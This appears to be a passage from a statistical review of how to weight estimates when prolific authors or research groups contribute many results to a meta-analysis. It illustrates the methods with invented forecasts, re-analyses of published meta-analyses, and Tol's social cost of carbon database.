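yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall mean, uⱼ is the distance of author j's general view from that mean, and vᵢⱼ is the distance of one forecast from its author's general view. The uⱼ have variance τ², the between-author variance, and the vᵢⱼ have variance ω², the within-author variance. All these distances are independent of each other.

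The weight of an author with m forecasts follows from the variance of that author's average. Every forecast by author j contains the same uⱼ, so averaging them does nothing to reduce it. The vᵢⱼ are independent, and their average has a variance of ω²/m. The author's average therefore has a variance of τ² + ω²/m. The averages of different authors are independent, and the most precise way to combine independent numbers is to weight each by 1 divided by its variance:

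author's weight = 1 / (τ² + ω²/m).

If τ² is zero, authors don't differ in their general views, and an author's weight is m/ω², which is proportional to the number of forecasts, so every forecast counts equally. If ω² is zero, each author repeats the same forecast, and the weight is 1/τ² for everyone, which is author weighting. When both are positive, an author's weight rises with each new forecast but never exceeds 1/τ².

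For the ten forecasts, suppose that τ² is 100 and ω² is 25, so authors typically differ from the overall mean by ten years and from their own general view by five. A's weight is 1/104.2, B's is 1/112.5, and C and D have 1/125 each. As shares of the total, these are 27.8%, 25.8%, 23.2% and 23.2%. The pooled mean is

0.278 × 2031 + 0.258 × 2046 + 0.232 × 2050 + 0.232 × 2061 ≈ 2046.2.

Its standard error is 5.4 years under the model and 6.4 years under the cluster-robust formula. Together, A's six forecasts have only 1.2 times the weight of C's single forecast, and more forecasts from A could not raise this ratio above 1.25.

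Two forecasts by the same author have a correlation of r = τ²/(τ² + ω²), here 0.8, and each author's weight is proportional to their effective number of estimates. A's six forecasts count as 1.2 independent ones, B's two count as 1.1, and C's and D's single forecasts count as one each. In the following table, the total variance stays at 125 and only its split between and within authors changes.

| Between-author variance | Within-author variance | Correlation r | A's share | Mean |
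|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 0 | 60% | 2038.9 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.2 | 45% | 2042.1 |
| 62.5 | 62.5 | 0.5 | 34% | 2044.7 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.8 | 28% | 2046.2 |
| 125 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 2047.0 |

In practice the analyst estimates the two variances from the collection. Haghnejad and Farahati prefer restricted maximum likelihood, a fitting method that accounts for the information used to estimate the mean. For the ten forecasts, the simpler analysis of variance gives a τ² of about 187 and an ω² of about 1. The pooled mean is then 2047.0, the same as under author weighting, because A and B hardly vary their answers.

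That result is sensible if A's forecasts are sensitivity runs. But the model would produce the same weights if A had carried out six separate investigations and each had given a date of about 2031. It treats agreement among one author's forecasts as repetition, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether that is correct.

The model also assumes that the number of forecasts an author makes is unrelated to what the author predicts. If people who expect early dates publish more, the average across forecasts differs from the average across authors, and the multilevel mean falls somewhere between them without estimating either. The model also requires each forecast to belong to one author, so the analyst must define author clusters first if the data include joint papers.

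A model with an added level may still not capture the dependence. Peacor and Song added meaningless explanatory variables to the ecological meta-analyses they re-ran. The number of vowels in the first author's name had a statistically significant effect half the time. A variable with two randomly assigned values was significant 38% of the time on average, when the rate should have been 5%. Significant results remained too common even after they included a random effect for each paper, so the dependence was more complex than the extra level could represent.

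### Too few authors

Multilevel models and cluster-robust standard errors both need many clusters, even when the number of estimates is large. The between-author variance is estimated from differences between authors, and the ten forecasts give only four author means, with a variance of 154. If authors' views follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from 49 to about 2,140. Authors might therefore typically differ from the overall mean by anywhere from 7 to 46 years.

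The within-author variance has a different weakness. C and D made only one forecast each, so they provide no information about it, and A supplies five of the six independent comparisons used to estimate it. The consistency of A, the most prolific author, therefore largely determines every author's weight.

In this example, the value of τ² hardly affects the pooled mean. The weights depend on the ratio of the two variances, and with ω² at about 1, any τ² between 49 and 2,140 leaves the mean within a tenth of a year of 2047. Over the same range, however, the standard error varies from 3.5 to 23 years.

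Cluster-robust standard errors fail for a similar reason. The formula estimates each cluster's variance very poorly, from a single squared total, and relies on the errors averaging out over many clusters. In simulations Hedges reported, the confidence intervals were about right with ten studies of two to five estimates each. A dominant author makes the problem worse. With equal weights for the ten forecasts, A's squared total makes up 73% of the sum, so the standard error depends mostly on that one number.

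*Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) offers corrections for collections with few studies. Irsova and colleagues advise economists with fewer than 30 studies to use a wild bootstrap. In its usual form, the analyst reverses the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters, recalculates the test statistic, repeats this many times and compares the real statistic with the results. With four authors as the clusters, there are only 16 patterns of signs, and half of them mirror the other half, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, which is too large for any result to pass a 5% test. With so few authors, printing each author's mean is more informative than attaching a margin of error to the average of the four.

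### Generalized weights for overlapping samples

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two estimates belong together, but economic studies often share only part of their data. One study may cover the US economy from 1949 to 1973 and another from 1949 to 1967. Pedro Bom and Heiko Rachinger proposed generalized weights for such cases in *A generalized-weights solution to sample overlap in meta-analysis* (2020) and extended the method in *Accounting for sample overlap in economics meta-analyses* (2024).

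For each pair of estimates, the analyst counts the observations C that appear in both samples. If the samples contain N₁ and N₂ observations, the correlation between the estimates' errors is approximately

r = C / √(N₁ × N₂).

The two US studies have 25 and 19 annual observations and share 19, so r is 0.87. Multiplying r by the two reported standard errors gives the covariance. The analyst enters the covariances in a matrix, with the variances on the diagonal, and computes the weights with the formula that Bates and Granger, and later Winkler, used for correlated experts. The formula gives more weight to estimates from large samples and less to those from heavily reused samples.

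Bom and Rachinger ran simulations in which the true effect was zero, half of the estimates came from overlapping samples, and those estimates correlated at 0.5 on average. The false-positive rate of a standard random-effects model rose from 12% with 32 estimates to 28% with 128 and 54% with 512. Generalized weights kept the rate close to the intended 5% in all three cases.

They also re-analysed 578 estimates from 68 studies of how much a country's output rises when it has more public capital, such as roads and power lines. Nearly half of the estimates used US data. With standard weights, a 1% increase in public capital went with a 0.126% increase in output (standard error 0.008). Generalized weights changed the average only to 0.134 but raised the standard error to 0.013, so the overlap had mainly made the average look more precise than it was.

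Haghnejad and Farahati see two advantages over clustering and multilevel models. The analyst doesn't have to sort estimates into separate groups or estimate many parameters jointly. Zhang, Friede and Mathes (2026) object in *Identifying the potential of sample overlap in evidence synthesis of observational studies* that the number of shared observations is rarely available outside genetics, and that the resulting weights are harder to interpret than ordinary ones. Their objection is strongest in medicine, where patients in different registries are hard to match. It is weaker for national economic data, because the analyst can count the overlap when papers state their countries and years.

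Most expert forecasts have no sample to count, but the method could help with those that extrapolate a published series. If one forecaster fits a trend to annual data for 1990–2020 and another to data for 2000–2025, they share 21 observations, and r is 0.74. But this figure covers only the noise in the data. Both forecasters also assume that the trend will continue, and if it doesn't, both will be wrong however little their data overlap. Replacing clusters with a degree of overlap for each pair is still useful, and co-author network methods do this with shared authors instead of shared observations.

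### Analyst discretion over weights

For the ten forecasts, the methods above give results from 2038.9 to 2049.8. An analyst who favours an early date can weight the estimates equally and report cluster-robust standard errors, which looks careful but leaves the mean near A's forecasts. One who favours a late date can classify A and B as a single research group. Both could cite respectable literature, and a reader who saw only one result would have no reason to suspect that the analyst had made a choice.

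Krueger considered equal study weights a safeguard because they limit what an analyst can gain by extracting more estimates from a favoured study. But the analyst still decides what counts as a separate study and, with author weighting, which authors belong together. Years of debate may also fail to settle the choice of weights. In the class-size literature, some reviews weighted each estimate equally and others weighted each study equally, according to Opatrny, Havranek and colleagues (2023).

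Pustejovsky and Tipton acknowledge that their wider range of working models gives analysts more freedom, and compare misusing that freedom to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one produces a significant result. They recommend choosing the model based on how the data arose, without comparing results across models, and registering the choice publicly before the analysis. An analyst who doesn't yet know the structure of the data can register a rule for choosing the model. Someone compiling forecasts could use names and affiliations to define the author clusters before looking at any forecast dates.

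### Guidelines in economics

Irsova and colleagues tell economists to collect every estimate, not just one per study, and to aim for at least 30 estimates from at least ten studies. When studies contribute several estimates, they require analysts to repeat the main analysis with each estimate also weighted by 1/m, and to cluster the standard errors by study. They say the better set of weights depends on whether the estimate or the study is the natural unit of analysis, and they cite Krueger's result as proof that the choice can matter.

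Some of the guidelines' advice suits forecasts badly. They rely on reported standard errors, which most forecasts lack. As a last resort, they let an analyst infer a study's precision from the spread of its estimates. In the invented example, that would give A's first paper a standard error of 0.5 years and B's paper 1.0. A's paper would then get more than four times the weight of B's because A varied few assumptions.

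Both required adjustments also apply only at the study level. For the ten forecasts, they give a mean of 2041.8 with a standard error of 5.1 years, and A still has half the weight. Clustering by author raises the standard error of the mean to 7.3 years. To reduce A's share as well, the analyst has to apply the 1/m weights to authors or author clusters instead of studies.

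## Re-analyses and simulations: does authorship change the pooled result?

Changing the weights moved the mean of the ten invented forecasts by up to 11 years. In real meta-analyses the effect is usually much smaller. Between them, two teams have re-run nine published meta-analyses to account for co-authorship. Most of the pooled estimates barely changed, but one changed by a factor of two. A third team corrected for dependence between estimates from the same paper. All these meta-analyses pooled trials, experiments or field studies, so they show how the corrections behave on real author networks, but not how similar co-authors' forecasts are.

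### Finding groups in a co-author network

In *Using collaboration networks to identify authorship bias in meta-analyses*, Moulin and Amaral (2019) wanted to define research groups without relying on the analyst's judgement. They drew a network in which each author is a point and a line joins any two authors who wrote a paper in the meta-analysis together. The line has more weight if the pair produced more results together.

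The Louvain method, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the network into author clusters. It looks for the division with the highest *modularity*:

modularity = Σ [L꜀/L − (d꜀/2L)²].

Here L is the number of lines in the network, L꜀ is the number inside cluster c, and d꜀ is the number of line ends attached to the cluster's members. The first term is the share of lines inside the cluster, and the second is the share expected there if lines joined authors at random. The algorithm starts with each author in a separate cluster and moves authors one at a time into a neighbour's cluster whenever this raises the modularity. It then treats each cluster as a single point and repeats the process until no move raises the modularity.

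This solves the earlier problem of a chain in which A has written with C, C with D, and D with B. A single cluster of all four has a modularity of 0. If A and C form one cluster and D and B another, each cluster contains one of the three lines and three of the six line ends. The modularity is then 2 × (1/3 − 1/4), or 0.17, so the algorithm chooses two clusters. The drawback is that C and D are in different clusters even though they have written a paper together.

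Moulin and Amaral assign each paper to the cluster that contains most of its authors. For each cluster, they test whether its average result differs from the average of all the other results, using a stricter threshold when there are more clusters. They then add the clusters as a level in a multilevel model and compare its estimate with that of a standard random-effects model.

### Four biomedical meta-analyses

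Moulin and Amaral applied the method to four meta-analyses from different fields, which they did not sample systematically.

| Subject | Papers | Author clusters | Most results from one cluster | Clusters that differed from the rest | Change in the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-movement therapy for post-traumatic stress | 22 | 16 | 3 | 1 (6%) | Almost none |
| Homeopathic treatment | 51 | 40 | 3 | 3 (8%) | Almost none |
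| Fear memory in rodents | 10 | 6 | 15 | 4 (67%) | Twofold |
| A blood protein in bipolar disorder | 32 | 21 | 10 | 5 (24%) | Slight, with a wider interval |

In the two collections of clinical trials, no cluster had more than three results, so none could shift the average much. Moulin and Amaral reshuffled the results among the clusters 1,000 times to test whether the clusters explained more of the variation than chance would. They found no significant effect of authorship in either collection.

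The rodent experiments tested whether a particular way of weakening a fear memory works. One cluster supplied 15 results, and four of the six clusters differed significantly from the rest. When most groups disagree with the others, there is no consensus to define an outlier, and the pooled estimate depends heavily on how much weight each group gets. But there is little evidence for the size of the correction, because six clusters are too few to estimate the variance between groups well. The clusters also contain only ten papers in total, so it is hard to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the paper.

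In the bipolar data, which compared levels of the protein BDNF in patients and healthy people, authorship explained less of the variation. The correction mainly reduced the apparent certainty of the result.

Moulin and Amaral suspect that strong authorship effects are typical of animal research, where a single laboratory often produces much of the work and each paper reports several experiments. A collection of forecasts with a few prolific authors is more like the rodent data than the clinical trials.

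Moulin and Amaral tested how much omitting outside collaborations changes the network, using 87 authors who had published on fear memory. The papers in the meta-analyses gave 248 links and 14 clusters. When they added collaborations from the authors' whole careers and verified them by hand, they got 272 links and 11 clusters, so an analyst who relies on the collected papers alone will count some collaborators as independent. An automatic search by surname and initials gave 293 links and 9 clusters because it confused different people with the same name.

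### Distances between papers

Rieck and colleagues measure how close each pair of papers is instead of using clusters. In their network, each point is a paper, and a line joins any two papers that share an author. The *geodesic distance* between two papers is the number of lines on the shortest path between them, or infinity if no path exists. The *Jaccard distance* is the fraction of the two papers' authors who wrote only one of them.

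Suppose the first of three papers is by A alone, the second by A and C, and the third by C and D. The second paper is at geodesic distance 1 from each of the others. Its Jaccard distance is 0.5 from the first, because they share one of two authors, and 0.67 from the third, because they share one of three. The first and third papers share no authors, so their Jaccard distance is 1, the same as for papers with no link at all, but their geodesic distance of 2 reflects the indirect link through the second paper. Rieck and colleagues recommend geodesic distance as the standard measure, with Jaccard distance as a possible addition.

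To find out whether authorship matters, they plot the similarity of results against distance in a *correlogram*. The similarity of two results is 1 minus the ratio of their difference to the largest difference in the collection. A flat line means that papers by connected authors agree no more than papers by unconnected authors. In the invented example, only A's three papers are connected. Their average dates differ by a mean of 0.8 years, compared with 18.3 years for the other twelve pairs of papers. The largest difference is 30.25 years, so similarity falls from 0.97 for connected papers to 0.39 for unconnected ones.

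If the correlogram slopes down, the analyst adds a random effect for each paper and allows closer papers to have more strongly correlated effects. Biologists use the same technique to account for the resemblance between related species. The analyst can then subtract each paper's estimated effect from its result and plot a second correlogram, which should be roughly flat.

Graded distances can produce quite different weights from clusters. Suppose that four papers are equally precise. One is by A alone, one by A and C, one by C and D, and the fourth has no links to the others. The errors of directly linked papers correlate at 0.6, and those of papers two steps apart at 0.3. The best weights are then 27% each for A's solo paper and the paper by C and D, 7% for the paper by A and C, and 39% for the unlinked paper. The paper by A and C gets the least weight because it is directly linked to both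 of the others in the chain. If the analyst instead treats the three linked papers as one cluster with a correlation of 0.6 throughout, each gets 19% and the unlinked paper gets 42%.

One formula in this method probably contains a misprint and is worth checking before use. Rieck and colleagues explain that authorship should have little influence when unconnected papers already agree, since there is little disagreement to explain, and more when unconnected papers differ widely. Their printed formula does the opposite. It multiplies the distance between two papers, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the average similarity of unconnected papers, and subtracts the product from 1. If that similarity is 0.9, the most distant papers get a correlation of 0.1, while close papers get one near 1. Multiplying by 1 minus the similarity instead would give the most distant papers 0.9, which matches the explanation.

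### Simulated networks and nine re-analyses

Rieck and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks of 400 papers, generating 50 networks for each combination of bias size and connectedness between papers. They counted a correction as successful if the standard model found a significant effect and the corrected model did not. The success rate rose with both bias and connectedness. It was low when both were small, because a false positive in such a network usually results from chance rather than shared authors.

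A method could succeed by this measure merely by widening the confidence interval, which would make significant results non-significant even if the estimate remained wrong. Most of the simulated networks also had clusters of nearly equal size, so they provide little evidence about collections dominated by one group, where Rieck and colleagues expect the correction to matter most.

Rieck and colleagues re-analysed nine meta-analyses from psychology, biology, ecology and medicine, each with 10 to 457 primary studies. The correction changed the estimates by 0 to 0.25 and did not alter whether any result was significant. All the changes were small except one, which affected an explanatory variable in a meta-analysis of how a mother's diet affects the behaviour of young rodents. Neither measure of distance explained much of the variation in results. Rieck and colleagues conclude that authorship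 rarely distorts an overall result, but note that nine meta-analyses are a small sample.

The nine include all four that Moulin and Amaral had examined, and Rieck and colleagues report that the two methods gave similar results for those four. This is compatible with the twofold change in the rodent data, because a shift of at most 0.25 can double an estimate of 0.25 or less. Such a shift would matter to readers who need to know the size of the effect, even if those looking for a change in significance would call it harmless.

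Rieck and colleagues still recommend the correction as a routine step. When they added distances that explained none of the variation, the estimates and confidence intervals stayed the same, so an unnecessary correction did no harm. The main drawback is the time it takes to clean up authors' names. They also consider the correction more practical than a multilevel model, for which statisticians recommend at least 20 data points per cluster. Few author clusters are that large, and many papers have no links at all, but distances can be used even for a group of two papers.

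### Estimates from the same paper

Dependence can distort comparisons between groups of estimates more than it distorts a single average. *Ecological meta‐analyses often produce unwarranted results* (Peacor, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined such comparisons, for example between habitat types, in the 14 meta-analyses described earlier.

When Peacor and colleagues added a random effect for each paper, the p-value rose more than thirtyfold in nine of the 14 comparisons. Twelve had been significant when they re-ran the original analyses, and four of these were no longer significant with the random effect. In one meta-analysis, with 36 estimates from 17 papers, the p-value rose from 0.003 to 0.89. Where a meta-analysis offered several comparisons, the team had picked the one with the lowest p-value, so these comparisons are not necessarily typical.

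Comparisons between categories are vulnerable because all the estimates from one paper usually fall into the same category. If a paper with unusually high results contributes thirty estimates for one kind of habitat, a difference between two papers looks like a difference between two habitats, supported by thirty observations. This is why the randomly assigned variable described earlier was significant so often. Adding the paper effect cut its rate of significant results from 38% to 12.7%, still well above the intended 5%. Comparing the forecasts of two professions carries the same risk, since each forecaster belongs to only one profession.

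The remaining excess may arise because some estimates in a paper share a control group while others don't, or because papers by the same authors resemble one another. Peacor and colleagues propose measuring the distance between estimates by location, investigator or other attributes, and Rieck and colleagues do this for authors.

*A meta-evaluation of the quality of reporting and execution in ecological meta-analyses* (Pappalardo et al., 2023) found more estimates than papers in all but one of the meta-analyses it reviewed. Two-thirds of the meta-analyses acknowledged some form of dependence. The usual remedies were to select among the estimates (55%) or average them (32%), and only 16% modelled the dependence explicitly.

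### When the correction matters

Much of the apparent disagreement between these re-analyses arises because they measured different things. Rieck and colleagues looked mainly at the pooled estimate, while Peacor and colleagues looked at the significance of comparisons. Dependence can distort significance even when the pooled estimate barely changes.

How far a correction moves the average follows from simple arithmetic. If a correction changes one cluster's share of the total weight and leaves the average of everyone else's results unchanged, then

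shift = (new share − old share) × (cluster's mean − mean of the rest).

The trials of eye-movement therapy contributed 22 results in 16 clusters. The largest cluster had three results, which is 14% of the weight if every result counts equally and 6% if every cluster does. Even if that cluster's mean were one standard deviation from the rest, weighting clusters equally would move the pooled estimate by only 0.07 standard deviations. In the invented example, author weighting cuts A's share from 60% to 25%, and A's mean is about 20 years earlier than the others'. Multiplying the 35-point cut by 20 years gives 7 years, which accounts for most of the 8-year shift.

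Neither a large cluster nor a wide spread of results is enough on its own for reweighting to change the pooled average. If all clusters have the same number of equally precise estimates, weighting clusters equally gives the same average as weighting estimates equally, however much the clusters disagree. If all the estimates agree, no choice of weights can change the average.

Connectedness, the proportion of all pairs of papers joined by a chain of shared authors, determines how much overlap there is to correct. It was extremely low in most of the nine re-analysed networks, even though they contained many tight groups. For example, if forty papers fall into ten separate groups of four, all the papers within each group are connected, but only 60 of the 780 possible pairs, or 8%, are connected. There is then little overlap to correct unless a few groups are much larger than the others.

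The number of estimates per paper is a poor guide to how severe the problem is. Peacor and colleagues expected more false positives in meta-analyses with more estimates per paper, but found no significant relation among the 14. An analyst can judge the risk better by listing each cluster's share of the weight next to its mean result. Rieck and colleagues similarly recommend plotting all results, sorted and coloured by cluster. The correlogram averages over many pairs, so it can miss one small group with unusual results.

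### Why a cluster may differ from the rest

A test that compares one cluster with everyone else is bound to single out prolific authors. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a multilevel model, that authors' general views typically differ from the overall mean by ten years, and that their individual forecasts typically differ from their own general view by five. The average of six forecasts by one author then has a standard error of about two years. If that author's view is ten years from the mean, the gap is about five standard errors, and the test will probably report a significant deviation. The test will miss an author with equally unusual views who made only one forecast. A significant deviation may therefore mean only that authors differ and that this one published enough forecasts for the test to detect the difference.

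Groups' results also differ because they make different technical choices. In *Same data, different analysts* (Gould and colleagues, 2025), 174 teams analysed two ecological datasets to answer questions set in advance. Results varied substantially among teams given the same dataset, so the variation came from how they analysed it. In ordinary research, groups may also study different places, species or patients. Peacor and colleagues give the example of laboratory and field experiments, which may produce different results for sound ecological reasons. If each paper uses only one setting and the analyst leaves the setting out of the model, the effect of the setting looks like an effect of the paper.

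Some differences do seem to follow researchers' convictions. In psychotherapy research, *allegiance* means a researcher's belief that one treatment is superior. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti et al., 2015) compared trials with and without signs of allegiance in 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials. The odds ratio in favour of the preferred treatment was 1.31 times as large when allegiance was present (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The effect was significant for every form of therapy except cognitive behavioural therapy.

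Such an effect doesn't require dishonesty. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a review of trials comparing humanistic therapy with other kinds, describes allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas at the expense of objectivity. Many researchers in those trials favoured the rival therapy, and many of the humanistic treatments were not bona fide therapies. If researchers test a weak version of the treatment they doubt, they can find a difference without manipulating the data. One remedy is for supporters of each therapy to plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

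Evidence that political beliefs affect results is weaker. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses an experiment in which 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy, then used the same data to produce 1,253 estimates of how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Borjas and Breznau gave each team the same total weight and found that teams in favour of immigration estimated more positive effects than teams against it. Five research design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

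Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the result to a coding error that in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams. When they corrected it, the association was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from an earlier paper that Breznau co-wrote. The teams' estimates varied, but the experiment doesn't establish that ideology was the cause.

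Deviating results can also be a sign of misconduct. Abou-Setta and colleagues (2019), in *Can authorship bias be detected in meta-analysis?*, compared each author's results with everyone else's in 35 trials that reported deaths among 10,880 patients. Only one author team stood out, and it had a history of retractions for data manipulation and ethical violations. But the result was marginal, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. If an analyst tests a few dozen teams at the 5% level, one or two will stand out by chance. The retractions were much stronger evidence against this team than the test.

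Moulin and Amaral acknowledge that what they call authorship bias need not come from the authors' beliefs. When their paper appeared in a journal in 2020, its title used "authorship dependence" instead. An analyst can give each estimate from a prolific cluster less weight without proving bias, but removing the cluster altogether requires evidence that its results are wrong. That evidence is especially hard to get for forecasts, because the group that disagrees with everyone else may turn out to be right.

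## Economic estimates: the social cost of carbon and climate damage

Economists' estimates of the harm from climate change are more like expert forecasts than trials and experiments are. They depend on models of the next century or more, nobody can yet check them against outcomes, and most come without a standard error. *Climate damage* is the loss from a given amount of warming, usually given as a share of world gross domestic product (GDP). The *social cost of carbon* is the damage done by emitting one more tonne, added up over all future years. Governments use it to value cuts in emissions.

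To calculate the social cost of carbon, an economist runs a model that links emissions to warming and warming to damage, once with and once without a small extra emission. The social cost is the difference in damage, discounted to the present. It depends heavily on the *pure rate of time preference*, the rate at which the economist discounts future welfare merely because it comes later. Some papers give the cost in dollars per tonne of carbon ($/tC) and others in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon forms 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $100/tC is about $27 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

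### Tol's database

Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, has collected estimates of the social cost of carbon for more than two decades. *The Marginal Costs of Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (Tol, 2003) was the working paper behind the first published meta-analysis, *The marginal damage costs of carbon dioxide emissions* (Tol, 2005). Tol enlarged the collection for *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Tol, 2008) and again for *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (Tol, 2021). *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2025.1)* (Tol, 2024) describes the 2025 version.

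| Account | Papers | Estimates | Estimates per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 22 | 88 | 4.0 |
| 2005 | 28 | 103 | 3.7 |
| 2008 | 47 | 211 | 4.5 |
| 2021 | 207 | 5,905 | 28.5 |
| 2025 | 446 | 14,152 | 31.7 |

The number of papers grew, but the number of estimates per paper grew faster. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2024) includes 5,458 estimates from 20 papers published in 2021. The 2025 version adds only 53 estimates from seven more papers published that year. Papers from 2021 would have 39% of the weight in the 2025 database if every estimate counted equally, but 6% if every paper counted equally.

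How many estimates a paper contributes depends partly on how many its authors choose to report. Tol mentions that Chris Hope, who built a model called PAGE, routinely runs large numbers of simulations and never reports the full results. A 2020 paper by Ivan Rudik is based on 50,000 simulations. If Rudik had listed each one as an estimate, the paper would have contributed more than three times as many estimates as the 2025 database contains.

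### Prolific authors and their networks

According to Tol's 2024 analysis, the ten most prolific authors account for almost half of the literature, with William Nordhaus contributing the most. In the 2025 database, which divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, the top ten account for only 29%. Nordhaus has the equivalent of 8.1%, and Tol is an author on the most papers, 43.

The database grew from 323 papers to 446 between the two versions, but at most 47 of the additions could have been published in 2024. Many of the others were older papers that Tol had overlooked until another team found them, so this fall in concentration doesn't show that new authors suddenly came to dominate the field. A compiler's search affects the measured concentration because papers by well-known authors are the easiest to find. It also affects the average estimate, which is $406/tC for the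 studies already in the database and $538/tC for the new ones.

Tol also mapped who had written with whom. Authors with at least five papers belonged to seven co-author networks, which together linked 160 of the 332 authors then in the database. The largest had 116 members, including the five most prolific authors, and its estimates averaged $156/tC. The smallest consisted of Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg, whose estimates averaged $32/tC, significantly lower than those of any other network. Most of the other differences between networks were inconclusive. Tol expected two networks to merge soon, so he studied individual authors instead.

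The largest network also poses a practical problem for weighting by research group, because it contains a third of all the authors and joins people who have worked with different models and reached different conclusions. If it were treated as a single author cluster, Nordhaus, Tol and more than a hundred others would together get the same weight as Peck and Teisberg. An algorithm that splits networks into denser parts, or a measure of distance between papers, would be less crude.

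### What "author-weighted" means

Tol's papers describe many results as author-weighted. Tol defines the author weight as "the apparent weight the authors give to each estimate", so a study's preferred result gets more weight than its sensitivity runs. The term does not mean that each author counts equally.

In the 2003 working paper, Tol first gave each study a weight of 1, except for three studies that used two independent models and got a weight of 2. He then divided a study's weight among its estimates according to the preferences its authors had expressed. One of the studies with double weight, by Tol and Thomas Downing, contained four estimates:

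| Estimate ($/tC) | Author weight |
|---|---|
| 26.1 | 0.1 |
| 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 45.8 | 1.0 |
| 5.1 | 0.8 |

The simple average of the four is $20.1/tC, and the author-weighted average is $26.4/tC. Author weighting here gives each study the same total weight but divides it unequally within the study, so someone with 40 papers still has 40 times the weight of someone with one.

The current database adds a quality weight and a plausibility factor. Every paper starts with a quality score of 1 and gains a point each for peer review, an accepted method of calculation and scenarios that are not implausible. The best papers therefore count four times as much as the worst. Estimates below $1,594/tC keep their full weight, those above $11,571/tC get none, and the factor falls in a straight line between the two. An estimate of $4,000/tC keeps 76% of its weight. When Tol applies all three adjustments, the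 weight of an estimate is in effect

quality of the paper × authors' emphasis on the estimate × plausibility factor.

None of these terms depends on how many other papers the author has written. The database includes a separate file showing who wrote each paper, so another analyst could add a term that gives each author equal weight.

Some authors reproduce a rival's result only to argue against it, and counting that result at full weight would credit them with a view they reject. Weighting by authors' preferences avoids this, but authors rarely state those preferences as percentages. In the 2008 meta-analysis, Tol explains that he divided each study's weight using "my assessment of what the author thinks are more and less credible assumptions", and another careful reader could divide it differently.

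### How weights moved the early results

With only 88 estimates, the choice of weights changed the average threefold in the 2003 working paper.

| Weights | Mean ($/tC) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Every estimate equal | 109 | 217 |
| Author weights | 141 | 353 |
| Quality weights | 98 | 278 |
| Quality weights, peer-reviewed studies only | 45 | 47 |

Tol attributes the increase from $109 to $141 to studies that reproduced Nordhaus's low estimates before arguing that his assumptions were biased. Author weights reduced the influence of those reproductions. But the working paper's figures suggest that a larger cause was a single estimate of $1,667/tC, from a 1992 study by Olav Hohmeyer and Michael Gärtner. It had 1/88 of the weight when estimates counted equally and 1/25 under author weights, which totaled 25 across the 22 studies. It therefore contributed $19 to the $109 average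 and $67 to the $141 average.

Without the Hohmeyer and Gärtner study, the simple mean would be about $91/tC and the author-weighted mean about $77/tC, so author weights would have lowered the result instead of raising it. Hanushek's objection in the class-size debate, that equal study weights give too much influence to poor estimates, applies here too. Tol considered the study's method faulty, and it had not passed peer review, so the last row of the table excludes the study.

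The published version of the meta-analysis reports a mean of $93/tC. The Cato Institute's *What will climate change cost us* says that quality weights raise the mean to $129/tC. In the working paper, however, author weights raised the mean and quality weights lowered it, so $129/tC may well be the author-weighted figure.

By 2008 Tol had enough estimates to compare authors. The means below come from the version of the analysis that represents each estimate as a normal distribution.

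| Author | Estimates | Mean ($/tC) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 8 | 19 |
| Hope | 48 | 29 |
| Tol | 112 | 47 |
| All others | 53 | 143 |
| Whole sample | 211 | 88 |

The four counts add up to 221, so the table either includes some estimates twice or contains a small error. Tol found no statistically significant differences between the authors because the uncertainties were large, but noted that repeat contributors were less pessimistic than everyone else.

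If each estimate had counted equally and the group means had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been about $65/tC. It was $88/tC because the weights favoured estimates by people other than Nordhaus, Hope and Tol. These made up about a quarter of the estimates but must have held between 43% and 56% of the total weight to produce that figure. Equal weights for each person would probably have raised the mean further, since Nordhaus, Hope and Tol would each have had one share and the others many. The higher mean would not necessarily have been better. The others included Hohmeyer and Gärtner, and studies outside the peer-reviewed literature averaged $135/tC, compared with $49/tC for peer-reviewed studies.

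Weights seem to matter less in the larger collections. Tol reports that quality weights leave the main results of the 2021 analysis largely unchanged. Those weights are based on the quality of papers, however, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if each author counted equally.

### Author effects

Two authors' average estimates may differ only because they use different discount rates. Tol's 2024 analysis therefore used a regression that holds constant the pure rate of time preference, the year of publication and a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The regression estimates how far the results in five prolific authors' papers lie from the rest.

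| Author or co-author | Difference ($/tC) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Tol | −196 | 41 |
| Rick van der Ploeg | −176 | 49 |
| Christian Traeger | −132 | 57 |
| Nordhaus | −58 | 44 |
| Hope | −10 | 57 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and large relative to the overall weighted mean of $207/tC. In the same regression, raising the pure rate of time preference by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points would lower the estimate by as much. The three authors do not differ significantly from one another. The differences for Nordhaus and Hope are not significant either, so writing many papers is not by itself associated with low estimates.

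The regression doesn't show that these authors' beliefs caused the differences. Authors tend to keep using the same model, and this regression doesn't control for how the models translate warming into damage. In another of Tol's regressions, which does control for this, estimates using the damage function of FUND, a model Tol developed, are $101/tC lower than those using miscellaneous or undefined functions. Some of the apparent effect of Tol as an author may therefore be an effect of FUND. An analyst who wants to reduce dependence among the estimates could reasonably group them by author or by damage function, but the groups would differ.

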